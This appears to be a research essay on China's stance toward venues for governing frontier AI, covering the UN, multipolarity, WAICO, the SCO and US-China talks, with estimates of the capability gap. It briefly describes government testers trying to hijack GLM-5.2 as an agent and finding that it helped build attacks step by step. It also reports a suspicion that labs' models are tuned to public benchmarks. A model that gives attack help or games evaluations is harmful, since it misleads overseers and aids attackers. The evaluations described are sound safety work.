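# China's preferred venues for governing frontier AI: multilateralism, multipolarity and the prospects for an international agreement

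## The possible venues and what an agreement on frontier AI could cover

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build most of the models at or near the frontier, but their effects reach every country, and governments have been discussing common rules for several years. In July 2026, the Indian Express listed declarations, task forces, statements of principle and a few new institutions among the results of these discussions.

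Chinese officials say further rules should come from the United Nations, through "true multilateralism", their phrase for cooperation open to all states rather than a chosen group. They also want a more multipolar world, in which many states share power. Yet China has founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai, and in 2026 the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

Where would states agree rules for the most capable AI models, and does China's answer matter? A venue here means the body or meeting in which states negotiate, adopt or carry out an agreement. These steps can take place in different venues. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves in 1967, a committee in Geneva debated it, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in 1968.

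### Training, testing and compute

An agreement on frontier AI could limit the size or kind of model that developers may train. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates for many models, some of them labelled speculative. For 2025 models, it estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 4 × 10²⁴ for the May version of DeepSeek's R1. A ceiling of 10²⁶ would have ruled out Grok 4 but allowed the other three, including both Chinese models.

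The amount of computation used to train a model is also only a rough guide to its ability. That version of R1 used about a ninetieth as much as xAI's Grok 3 but scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities (142 against 139, with overlapping margins of error). A rule could instead cover particular kinds of work, for instance by restricting the use of AI to automate AI research.

An agreement might require testing a model before its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, already runs tests of this kind, though often after release. For the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the model three weeks after Z.ai, a Beijing company, had published it, and ran it on their own servers. They tested its mathematics, science and programming, and had it try to build working attacks from known flaws in the software engine behind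 the Chrome browser. They also tried to hijack it while it worked as an agent, and asked it for dangerous information. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models used for comparison.

Governments can evaluate AI models together. In July 2026 the British and American AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it well below that of the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It is much easier, though, for two allies to examine a third country's model than for China and the United States to examine each other's.

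Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and a compute rule would determine who may hold or rent them. The United States already restricts access on its own. In November 2026 it tightened its limits on advanced Nvidia chips and extended them to Chinese firms' remote use of data centres in South-East Asia, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*. Tencent said that month that its model training would slow. But control over American chips is limited in effect because Chinese firms can also train models without them. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

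### Who builds the models, and how far apart they are

The strongest public models in late 2026 are American, and Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of capable developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so an inspector would have far more firms to visit there than in the United States. Many of the Chinese developers also release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. The best open-weight models are Chinese.

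Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Government testers have reached similar estimates. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, and then found GLM-5.2, released in June, level with an OpenAI model from the previous December.

The gap in hacking ability looks smaller, though it may not stay that way. On a set of narrow cyber tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models in its 2025 evaluations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different measure.

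Some of the spread comes from the tests. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the Norwegian defence researcher Havard Tveit Ihle found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. Release dates also understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, adds two months to the lead to account for this, based on the writer's personal estimate.

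Model rankings change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. The Bloomberg analysts calculate that Chinese developers had narrowed the performance gap to as little as 3% in September, and they expect it to widen in 2027 as chip limits hold those developers back. The 3% measures a difference in scores rather than months, so it does not contradict the other figures. A lag of roughly six to nine months is a fair working estimate.

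### Whether China's consent matters

A lead of that size makes it hard to leave China out of an agreement. If only the United States required tests before release, a Chinese company could publish a comparable open-weight model some months later without those tests, and no government could recall it. The model's safeguards would offer little protection because, as CAISI notes, users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass them.

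ChinaTalk makes the best case that Washington could regulate without a deal, at least if regulation means a slowdown. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, and past trends in how ability grows with compute suggest that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half that. The analysis attributes most of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and also cites other benefits of following close behind, such as cheaper training data and proven techniques. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. Limits on compute would then shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and longer testing before release would roughly preserve it.

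The whole argument depends on the estimate that distillation contributes about six and a half months, and ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence for that estimate scarce. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also want American companies to slow down together if no deal with China is possible, and they too think the gap to estimate is the one during a slowdown.

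There is also a political difficulty in deciding when the United States is far enough ahead to slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. If no lead ever feels large enough, the United States may need an agreement with Beijing for reassurance, even if calculations of its lead suggest that it could slow down without one.

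How much China's consent matters therefore seems to depend on the measure. A short American slowdown could probably go ahead without it. Tests meant to catch every dangerous model before release would need China's consent, as would a limit on training that had to outlast the American lead.

### The kinds of venue

| Venue | Membership | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | One vote each; two-thirds majority on important questions, simple majority on others |
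| Regional: Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) | Ten Eurasian states, including China, Russia and India | Consensus |
| China-led: World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | States that join its founding agreement | Set by that agreement |
| Invited summit: for example New Delhi, 2026 | Whoever the host invites | No vote; each government decides whether to endorse the text |
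| Bilateral: US-China dialogue on AI | The United States and China | Both must agree |

Broad membership is hard to combine with binding decisions. The UN General Assembly includes every UN member state, but its resolutions on subjects like AI do not bind the states that vote for them. Two governments can quickly make a binding agreement, but it would not bind any other state. WAICO is formally open to all countries, since in July 2026 a Chinese assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, welcomed them all to join, according to a ministry statement in EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). The SCO does not include the United States, so it could endorse a rule for frontier AI or help carry one out, but it could not by itself produce one that covers the leading developers.

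### Who speaks for China

President Xi Jinping sets China's line on AI. He gave a keynote speech on the subject in Shanghai in July 2026, and lower officials have been elaborating on it since. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026), for example, the Foreign Ministry's lead official on AI took four passages from the speech in turn and attached Chinese policies to each. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, also sits on the Communist Party's Politburo, so his words carry more weight than an ordinary minister's. Ministry spokespeople apply the line to the day's news. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues white papers, which set out policy at length and go through more drafting than an answer at a press briefing.

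These texts are good evidence of China's position but much weaker evidence of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation. What they omit can also be informative. In September 2026, a reporter asked the spokesperson Guo Jiakun about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he replied that no single country or company could solve the problem alone and that the UN should be the main channel. In that account, he committed China to preventing loss of control but made no commitment on the pace of development.

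Two weeks later another reporter asked whether the new dialogue with Washington marked a change of position. Guo repeated the phrase about the UN and also called the dialogue "an important pathway", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Officials can therefore keep using the same phrase while practice changes. Xinhua and Global Times are both state media. They are reliable for an official's wording, but their praise for Chinese proposals doesn't show how other governments received them.

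DigiChina's *Forum* collected specialists' responses to Xi's July speech. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees significance in the prominent place Xi gave AI risk, which used to come near the bottom of such speeches, but she leaves open whether action will follow. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that the speech contains Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. She also warns that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, thinks the speech shouldn't be judged from Washington's perspective, because its intended audience is the large majority of countries with no frontier lab. Qian cautions that foreign readers often mistake the ambitions stated in policy documents for achievements.

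### Three readings of China's position

The simplest interpretation is that Beijing means its UN-first position, which its officials have stated consistently. Xinhua's *Chinese envoy calls for promoting AI for greater good* (2026) reports that China's deputy envoy to the UN, Sun Lei, backed a central UN role in May 2026. Sun Xiaobo and Guo said much the same in August and September. But repeating a position is easy, and Chinese support for a UN body with powers that could constrain Chinese companies would be better evidence.

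A more sceptical reading is that China uses the venues to gain influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way of steering developing countries towards Chinese technology. The Indian Express similarly sees China as trying to present itself as a champion of those countries and to help write the rules early instead of challenging them later. China could have these motives and still sincerely support the UN, where developing countries hold most of the votes. Telling the two readings apart would require cases in which following UN procedure would reduce China's influence.

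On the third reading, a frontier agreement depends on Washington and Beijing whatever the venue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke in May 2026 of "two AI superpowers" that were about to start talking, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The capability figures support him on who builds the models, but they are not evidence that other states would follow rules they had no part in writing. Wang Yi came close to this view in October, saying in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) that the two countries have the capability and responsibility to govern AI well together, and should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". He did not say which venue would make those rules global.

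## What Chinese officials mean by multilateralism and multipolarity

Chinese officials often use "multilateralism" and "multipolarity" in the same sentence, and the two words look alike in English but are easier to tell apart in Chinese. Multipolarity is 多极化 (*duojihua*), roughly "many-pole-isation". Its last syllable marks a process, and the term concerns the distribution of power among states and the direction of history. Multilateralism is 多边主义 (*duobian zhuyi*), roughly "many-side-ism". Its ending marks a doctrine, as in the Chinese word for socialism, and the term concerns how states should act.

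In international relations, a pole is a state or group of states so powerful that others have to plan around it; the Cold War had two. Chinese officials usually treat the growing number of poles as a fact that governments must adapt to. The *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February 4, 2022* (USC US-China Institute, 2022) lists multipolarity alongside economic globalisation among the "processes and phenomena" of the time. Wang Yi told a Beijing forum in October 2025 that the "tide of history cannot be reversed", according to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese Foreign Ministry affirms ‘respect’ for US* (2025).

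At his annual press conference in March 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the Global South (broadly, the developing countries) had increased its share of the world economy from 24% to more than 40% over 40 years, and that this made the Global South a key driver of multipolarity (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *中共中央政治局委员、外交部长王毅就“中国外交政策和对外关系”回答中外记者提问*, 2026, bilingual transcript).

A government can practise or abandon multilateralism, unlike a trend, which it cannot sign or break. Officials usually use the verb "practise" (践行) with the word. At the same press conference, Wang summed up multilateralism as all countries discussing the world's affairs and writing international rules together.

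Multipolarity and multilateralism can each exist without the other. Josep Borrell, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, complained at the UN that the world was becoming more multipolar while multilateralism weakened. A world of five strong powers that ignored the UN would be multipolar but not multilateral. Yet states negotiated many UN treaties during the Cold War, when there were two poles.

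Official usage is not entirely consistent. Wang also said in March 2026 that multipolarity is what the international landscape "should look like", which is a preference as well as a forecast. Officials express this preference mostly through the two adjectives they now put before "multipolarity".

### "Equal" and "orderly"

Wang gave his fullest definition at a press conference in March 2024, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry summarised in *Wang Yi Elaborates on an Equal and Orderly Multipolar World* (2024). He said "equal" means equal rights, opportunities and rules for every nation. A few powers should not monopolise international affairs, and nobody should sort countries by their strength. He said it was unacceptable for some countries to sit at the table while others are on the menu. He also said all countries, whatever their size, should be able to take part in decision-making. This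 goes beyond equal protection under the rules, because every state would also help write them.

"Orderly" means that all states observe the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and the basic norms of international relations. Wang said multipolarity does not mean "multiple blocs, or fragmentation, or disarray", and that countries must act within the UN-centred international system.

In *The Chinese Philosophy of an Equal and Orderly Multipolar World Order*, Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, writes that Western scholars often ask whether multipolarity is a good thing at all, because in their experience a balance among several powers is short-lived and can end in war. He largely concedes the history, but argues that the multipolarity of the past, which the West dominated, was neither equal nor orderly, and that China is proposing a different kind. This probably doesn't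 resolve the concern, because "equal" and "orderly" describe how states ought to behave, and the worry is that strong states won't. The adjectives are still some evidence of Chinese preferences. Taken at face value, "orderly" counts against a world in which China and the United States each run a separate system of AI rules for their own partners.

Wang's March 2026 definition is shorter. "Equal" now means that large and small nations have the same standing in the international community, and that each "can find its place and play its role". The Chinese text has 应有的作用, a "due" role, which could be larger for a larger country, but the official English omits "due". The definition also no longer mentions taking part in decision-making. These changes are weak evidence of a shift in position, because Wang was answering a reporter's question and a government white paper restored "equal rights, equal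 opportunities, and equal rules" three months later. But Wang added that major countries have more resources and so should shoulder more responsibility and be the first to follow the rules. He seems to mean that countries have equal standing despite their differences in power and duty.

"Orderly" still meant that all countries should uphold widely recognised international rules, "namely" the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and the basic norms of international relations. By naming the Charter, Wang limits the rules that count. The United States and its allies speak of a "rules-based international order", and Chinese writers object that a small group of countries wrote those rules. However, the Charter's principles are very general. They cover sovereign equality, the peaceful settlement of disputes and the ban on the use of force, and would hardly settle a detailed question about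 testing an AI model. "Orderly" therefore indicates where rules should come from, but gives little guidance on their content.

Neither definition gives a number of poles. Wang called Europe a natural pole in March 2026. He had gone further in January 2024, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Implementing the Guiding Principles of the Central Conference* (2024), where he dismissed as a "myth" the idea that multipolarity belongs to a few big powers and wrote that every country or group of countries should have its place in the system. In Chinese official use, "multipolar" means something close to "nobody dominates", whereas in the academic meaning most countries are not poles and never will be.

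After the November 2026 summit of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC in Shenzhen, Wang repeated the formula's central claim that all states should have equal rights whatever their size and influence, according to Life.ru's *Большие и маленькие — на равных* (2026).

### The means and the result

China's State Council Information Office explains most clearly how the two ideas fit together in its June 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, which says Xi has called for "true multilateralism to foster an equal and orderly multipolar world". Multilateralism is thus the means of bringing about such a world. The paper later calls true multilateralism "the only path forward" and describes an equal and orderly multipolar world as a trend of the times.

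Wang gave the reasoning behind this in his January 2024 article. He argued that power is spreading anyway and that most countries welcome this, but that they have not agreed on how to reach a multipolar world or how each of them should take part. In his view, the change will not lead to turbulence if they all keep to the Charter and practise true multilateralism. On this account, economic growth creates the new poles, while multilateralism keeps the result peaceful and gives weaker states a voice in it.

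The white paper argues that the UN system is sound in principle but failing in practice in three ways. First, states defy the UN's authority. The paper accuses "a certain major power", plainly the United States, of leaving international organisations, withholding money, blocking Security Council resolutions and paralysing dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization. Second, UN bodies are slow and ineffective, with gaps in new fields such as AI. Third, developing countries have too little weight in those bodies. The paper calls for reform, saying the system "needs neither to be dismantled and rebuilt in full, nor replaced entirely".

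Much of the rest of the paper lists Chinese contributions. China paid less than 1% of the UN's regular budget in 2000 and more than 20% in 2025, making it the second-largest contributor, and it supplies more peacekeeping troops than any other permanent member of the Security Council. These are real commitments, but the paper's evidence that other governments agree with China is weaker. It cites the support of nearly 160 "countries and international organizations" without separating the two or making clear what they supported. A firmer figure is the 60 or so countries, about a third of the UN's members, that have joined a Chinese-led Group of Friends of Global Governance.

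### The five concepts of the Global Governance Initiative

The white paper largely defends the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed on 1 September 2025 at a meeting held alongside the SCO's summit in Tianjin. The initiative is a set of principles for reforming international institutions, with no treaty and no organisation of its own apart from the Group of Friends. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) gives each of the initiative's five concepts a function.

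| Concept | Function | What it asks of states |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign equality | "Foremost premise" | Respect every country's sovereignty and choice of political system, stay out of its domestic affairs, and let it share in decisions as an equal |
| International rule of law | "Fundamental safeguard" | Apply the Charter and international law to everyone alike, and write rules for new fields on the basis of broad consensus |
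| Multilateralism | "Basic pathway" | Decide global affairs together, with the UN as the core platform, and avoid arrangements that exclude others |
| People-centred approach | "Underpinning value" | Make people's well-being the purpose of global governance |
| Real results (later "real actions") | "Important principle" | Solve practical problems, with more resources from developed countries |

Multipolarity is not one of the five, all of which are things a government can do. This fits the distinction between a trend and a way of acting. The ministry names AI as one of six priority fields, along with international finance, cyberspace, climate change, trade and outer space. For a field like AI, the demand for broad consensus matters most. It requires more than agreement between the two countries that build the leading models, though the ministry does not define how broad the consensus has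 to be.

Critics see the initiative as a politely worded attack on American leadership. China-US Focus' *A Tale of Two Summits* (2025) describes it as the most direct Chinese challenge to the US-led order since the Cold War and a way of rallying developing countries behind Beijing. The commentary interprets the demand for an "equal and orderly" world as an accusation that Washington causes inequality and disorder. The white paper's passage about "a certain major power" supports that reading. The initiative may still state what China wants, even if it is aimed at the United States. The concept paper denies any plan to overturn the existing order or to "create another framework outside the current international system", and other governments can hold China to that denial.

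### "True" multilateralism and exclusive groups

Chinese officials use the word "true" to distinguish their multilateralism from a false kind, in which groups of like-minded countries make rules among themselves and then expect others to follow. They call these groups "small circles", "exclusive blocs" or, in the white paper, "exclusive governing clubs". In *Practicing True Multilateralism and Building a Just and Equitable Global Governance System*, Wang Yi (2025) urged the Security Council to break down small circles through greater solidarity. Wang Yiwei more bluntly describes Western multilateralism as an order that the United States leads through its alliances and that excludes countries with different values.

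In March 2026 Wang Yi said that creating parallel structures outside the UN "is unpopular and unsustainable". CNA's *China rejects ‘major power co-governance’, warns against bypassing UN* interpreted this as veiled criticism of recent American initiatives, including President Trump's Board of Peace.

China has also founded institutions outside the UN. In 2025 it led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, which settles disputes between states and which 33 countries initially signed up to. The white paper presents the new body as filling a gap, upholding the UN Charter and complementing the existing courts. Wang makes a similar case for the SCO and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Neither is open to every state, but he says both take the Charter as their primary guide.

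Chinese officials seem to accept even a small group as truly multilateral if it keeps to the UN Charter, adds to the UN's work instead of replacing it, and targets nobody. But the founders of almost any group could claim to meet these conditions. The G7, a club of rich democracies, also professes loyalty to the Charter. No neutral body judges such claims, and Chinese officials have not explained how an outsider could apply the conditions to a Chinese-led organisation and an American-led one and reach the same verdicts they do. They would say that American groups shut China out on purpose, which is sometimes true, and in those cases the complaint has force. Still, the phrase "true multilateralism" is not enough by itself to predict which venue China will accept for an AI agreement.

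### From 1997 to the "equal and orderly" formula

The language of multipolarity is much older than the two adjectives. In April 1997, Presidents Jiang Zemin and Boris Yeltsin signed the *Russian-Chinese Joint Declaration on a Multipolar World* (1997) in Moscow, which the United Nations circulated. They declared that the Cold War was over, that the bipolar system had vanished, and that a "positive trend towards a multipolar world" was gaining momentum, and they promised to promote it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia, China Find A Cause Against West* described the signing as a challenge to American dominance, though an official told the paper that it did not mean confronting the United States in every instance.

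The declaration already contained several of today's themes. It states that all countries, large or small, are equal members of the international community and that none should seek hegemony. It also states that no other organisation can take the UN's place and that developing countries are a force for multipolarity. The word "multilateralism" does not appear, and the adjective "multilateral" appears only once, in a phrase about coordination.

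The aim has also changed. Jiang and Yeltsin wanted "a new international order", while the 2025 concept paper calls for making the existing system work better. One likely reason is that China now has far more influence in that system, as its share of the UN budget suggests, and so has more to lose if the system collapses. China's rhetoric about American power has not softened.

The adjectives date from a Communist Party conference on foreign affairs in Beijing on 27 and 28 December 2023, where Xi gave the main speech. *A multipolar world benefits all* (Lan, 2024) reports that the official news release said China was calling for an "equal and orderly multipolar world" and a "universally beneficial and inclusive economic globalization". Such conferences set the line for the whole foreign policy apparatus. Wang's article appeared within three weeks, his press conference definition followed in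 March, and spokespeople have used the phrase ever since.

### The refusal of a "G2"

Americans have proposed more than once that the two largest economies should manage world problems together, as a "G2". Premier Wen Jiabao rejected the idea in 2009 as "baseless and wrong". The Star's *‘Not enthusiastic’* (2025) quotes his explanation that "multipolarisation and multilateralism" represented the larger trend and the will of the people. The two terms gave separate reasons for refusing, that power was spreading beyond two countries and that two countries had no right to decide for the rest.

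Donald Trump revived the term "G2" in October 2025, when he used it to describe his meeting with Xi in South Korea. China's first response was warm. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two countries could "jointly shoulder our responsibilities as major countries", and added that China would continue to practise true multilateralism and work for an equal and orderly multipolar world (Fortune, 2025). His remark about joint responsibilities repeated what Xi had told Trump.

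Observers disagreed about what this meant. The Pioneer's *China welcomes Trump’s G-2 remark* (2025) reported a favourable reaction. Al Majalla's *Trump’s bipolar vision misreads a multipolar world* argued that Beijing neither accepted nor rejected the term, but recast it as two major powers coordinating within a broader multilateral framework. Dominic Chiu of Eurasia Group offered a plausible guess, telling The Star that Chinese leaders probably welcomed the remark in private as an admission of equal status.

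In March 2026, a reporter asked Foreign Minister Wang Yi whether the United States and China could take joint responsibility for the world. Wang acknowledged that both have great influence but said the world has more than 190 countries. He said China does not accept the logic of 大国共治, "co-governance by major powers". In the foreign ministry's English version, he rejects the idea that "the world can be run by major countries".

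Wang's refusal covers joint rule but leaves room for close dealings with Washington. DW reports that in May 2026 Xi told Trump that theirs was the most important bilateral relationship in the world and that the two sides should see each other as partners. Zhao Minghao, a Chinese scholar of relations with the United States, made the same distinction in 2025, telling Fortune that the new G2 "does not mean China and the U.S. co-ruling the world". A US-China text on AI would be consistent with everything Wang said if other governments could debate, amend and join it, but not if the two governments imposed it on them. Most realistic proposals fall somewhere in between, and it is unclear whether the principle would rule them out.

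### Russian and Indian uses

Russia and China have signed declarations on multipolarity for nearly 30 years, but they use the word slightly differently. In May 2026 Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a new one, with Chinese and Russian texts. The Chinese text, published by Xinhua as *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, describes the two countries as "important forces" (重要力量) in a multipolar world and the world as gradually evolving towards multipolarity. The Kremlin's text, translated into English in Lottaz (2026), *Russia & China issue Declaration on Multipolarity*, describes the countries as "important centres of power" and the world as moving towards "a long-term state of polycentricity". The Chinese title refers to "advocating" multipolarity, while the Russian title refers to the "establishment" of a multipolar world.

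Some of the differences in wording may come from translation, and both governments signed the same commitments. But the differences are consistent. The Russian wording is closer to the academic meaning, in which a few great powers, including Russia, are the poles. The Chinese wording is less explicit about who the poles are, which suits a government telling 190 countries that they all have a place.

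According to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Sign ‘Multipolar World’ Declaration in Beijing* (2026), Putin said that Russian and Chinese teams were working together in international forums "to build a strong foundation for a multipolar world". Much like the white paper, he presents forums as a means to multipolarity, but he puts less emphasis on how they should make decisions.

India uses the word "multipolar" partly with China in mind. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has argued for years that a multipolar world must include a multipolar Asia, meaning a continent that no single power dominates. Neither of Wang Yi's definitions mentions the balance of power within a region. India also calls for "reformed multilateralism", and the reform it most wants is a permanent seat for itself on the Security Council. Governments that sign statements in favour of a multipolar world can therefore want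 different things from it.

### Whether there is such a thing as a multipolar venue

Chinese officials seem to describe the UN and groupings such as the SCO and BRICS all as multilateral, rather than calling the latter multipolar. The white paper groups "global and regional multilateral mechanisms" together and calls for all of them to play a constructive role. The concept paper calls the UN the core platform for multilateralism and then refers to "other global and regional multilateral institutions". When Xi met Putin in May 2026, he listed the UN, the SCO, BRICS and APEC together as "multilateral platforms" (多边平台), according to the Chinese readout translated in trackingpeoplesdaily's *Xi & Putin Outline Shared Vision for Multipolarity*.

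The official text closest to a counterexample is a China-Russia declaration of May 2025, in which the two governments said that the development of international law must take account of "the realities of a multipolar world" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2025). This could be a call for rule-making that reflects the new balance of power. But the same sentence places the work primarily under the UN, so the UN is still the venue for making law in a multipolar world.

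Wang Yiwei, a professor who does not speak for the government, calls the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank a vivid practice of an equal and orderly multipolar world. China proposed the development bank, which has its headquarters in Beijing. Wang describes a multipolar world as something the bank contributes to, and he praises the bank for following the normal rules of multilateral lenders.

A body can be multilateral in its procedure and also help make the world more multipolar, and Chinese officials claim both for the SCO and BRICS. The contrast between multilateral and multipolar venues therefore probably comes from outside observers. Some official may have used the phrase "multipolar venue", but it would not fit the definitions. In Beijing's terms, the choice is among multilateral venues of different sizes, with the UN ranked first.

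### The veto and great-power practice

The main objection to China's position is that China does not practise the equality it recommends. China is one of the Security Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution that the other fourteen members support. In a speech to the Council in February 2025, Wang Yi said that all countries have the right to "make decisions as equals". A few sentences later he insisted that the Council's resolutions bind every state and that every state should uphold the Council's authority, although most states have no seat on the Council when it adopts those resolutions.

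Chinese officials and scholars have several replies. One is the legal argument that the UN Charter establishes both sovereign equality and the veto, and that states accepted both when they joined. This is correct, but it weakens the claim that "equal" means equal rules for everyone.

Another reply is that the Council should be reformed. The white paper supports a larger share of seats for developing countries and "special arrangements" for Africa, to correct a historical injustice. It does not propose to abolish or limit the veto, though it criticizes how Washington uses it, complaining that "a certain major power" has blocked resolutions. China has also used its veto, usually together with Russia.

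Xi and Putin also appealed to self-restraint in their May 2026 declaration, which called on major powers to accept "special responsibilities" and not to abuse their strength. Wang Yiwei cites the infrastructure bank as proof that China can do this. The bank's most important decisions need a three-quarters majority, so China can block them with its share of just over a quarter of the votes, but he reports that it never has. This is some evidence of restraint, though China apparently did not need to insist on its way. It is weak evidence of equality, because no other member has the same power and members may not bring a proposal to a vote if they know China can block it.

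Wang Yiwei openly acknowledges that sovereign equality becomes "empty talk" when countries have very unequal capabilities, and he proposes helping poorer countries to develop. This may be the most serious of the replies, because it addresses the cause. But that development would take decades, and the veto would still exist afterwards.

The objection also applies to practice outside the UN. Trackingpeoplesdaily, a newsletter that follows the Communist Party's main newspaper, argues that the May 2026 declaration's talk of sovereign equality is contradicted by its sentence against forcing states to give up their neutrality. The newsletter reads that sentence alongside the 2022 joint statement, in which Russia and China opposed outside interference in their "common adjacent regions", and concludes that it refers to the neutrality of smaller countries near great powers. The sentence can also be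 read more innocently, as protecting small states' right to stay neutral. But the two leaders pledged full respect for the UN Charter four years after Russia invaded Ukraine, and DW notes that China, which calls itself neutral in that war, has become the largest buyer of Russian oil and gas. China also rejected the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea by a tribunal set up under the UN's law of the sea convention.

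Other great powers behave similarly, and the record does not make the Chinese position meaningless. But it suggests that "equal" is a claim about who should take part in decisions, not a promise that China will accept being outvoted on something it considers vital. Much would then depend on which part of the UN a frontier AI agreement involved, since an agreement could count as "UN-centred" whether it relied on the General Assembly or the Security Council. In the General Assembly, China would have one vote among 193. If the agreement relied on the Security Council for enforcement, China and the United States could each block any action against themselves.

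## Beijing's case for the United Nations as the main channel

Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, made the fullest official case for the UN in August 2026. At a two-day dialogue in Xi'an hosted by the ministry and the UN, he called the UN the "most universal, representative, and authoritative international organization", according to Xinhua's *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development* (2026). He wanted universally accepted rules, with equal participation and equal decision-making for all countries.

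Beijing argues that because AI affects people in every country, including the many that build no advanced models, all governments have a fair claim to take part in writing the rules. On this view, a rule that a few states write for everyone else without their consent lacks legitimacy, even if it is a good rule. The rules should therefore come from the UN, the only body with nearly every state as a member. Wang Yi put this more sharply in September 2024, when he said that the world has only one system and one set of rules, with the UN at its core. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study of how Chinese diplomats talk about AI, quotes his speech.

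The distribution of computing power strengthens Beijing's argument. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most of these other countries have no leading developer to regulate, and a seat at the UN may be their only influence over AI rules. China Daily (2026) reports that Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission said at a Chinese briefing in July that computing power was the binding constraint for most African countries.

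The case is partly practical, because open-weight models cross borders easily and governments are probably more willing to enforce a rule they helped to write. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that rival technology groups would also split technical standards and leave systems incompatible.

These points support a weaker conclusion than the one Chinese officials draw. If consent is what matters, every state should be able to debate and amend a rule before accepting it, but not every state has to help write the first draft. The United States and the Soviet Union had settled most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it went to the General Assembly. Universal membership also does not provide the UN with staff who can test a frontier model.

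### Exclusive groups and denied technology

Chinese officials also accuse groups of advanced countries of using security as a reason to keep technology from everyone else. In its 2023 initiative on AI governance, China opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", and the Chinese text adds 恶意 ("maliciously") before "obstruct". Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu complained to the Security Council in September 2025 of "high fences around a small yard", a reference to US export controls, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In July 2026, Xi objected to overstretching the idea of national security in AI.

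Fu gave the harshest version in September 2026. He said exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides turn technology into a political tool and help a major power keep its monopoly, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026).

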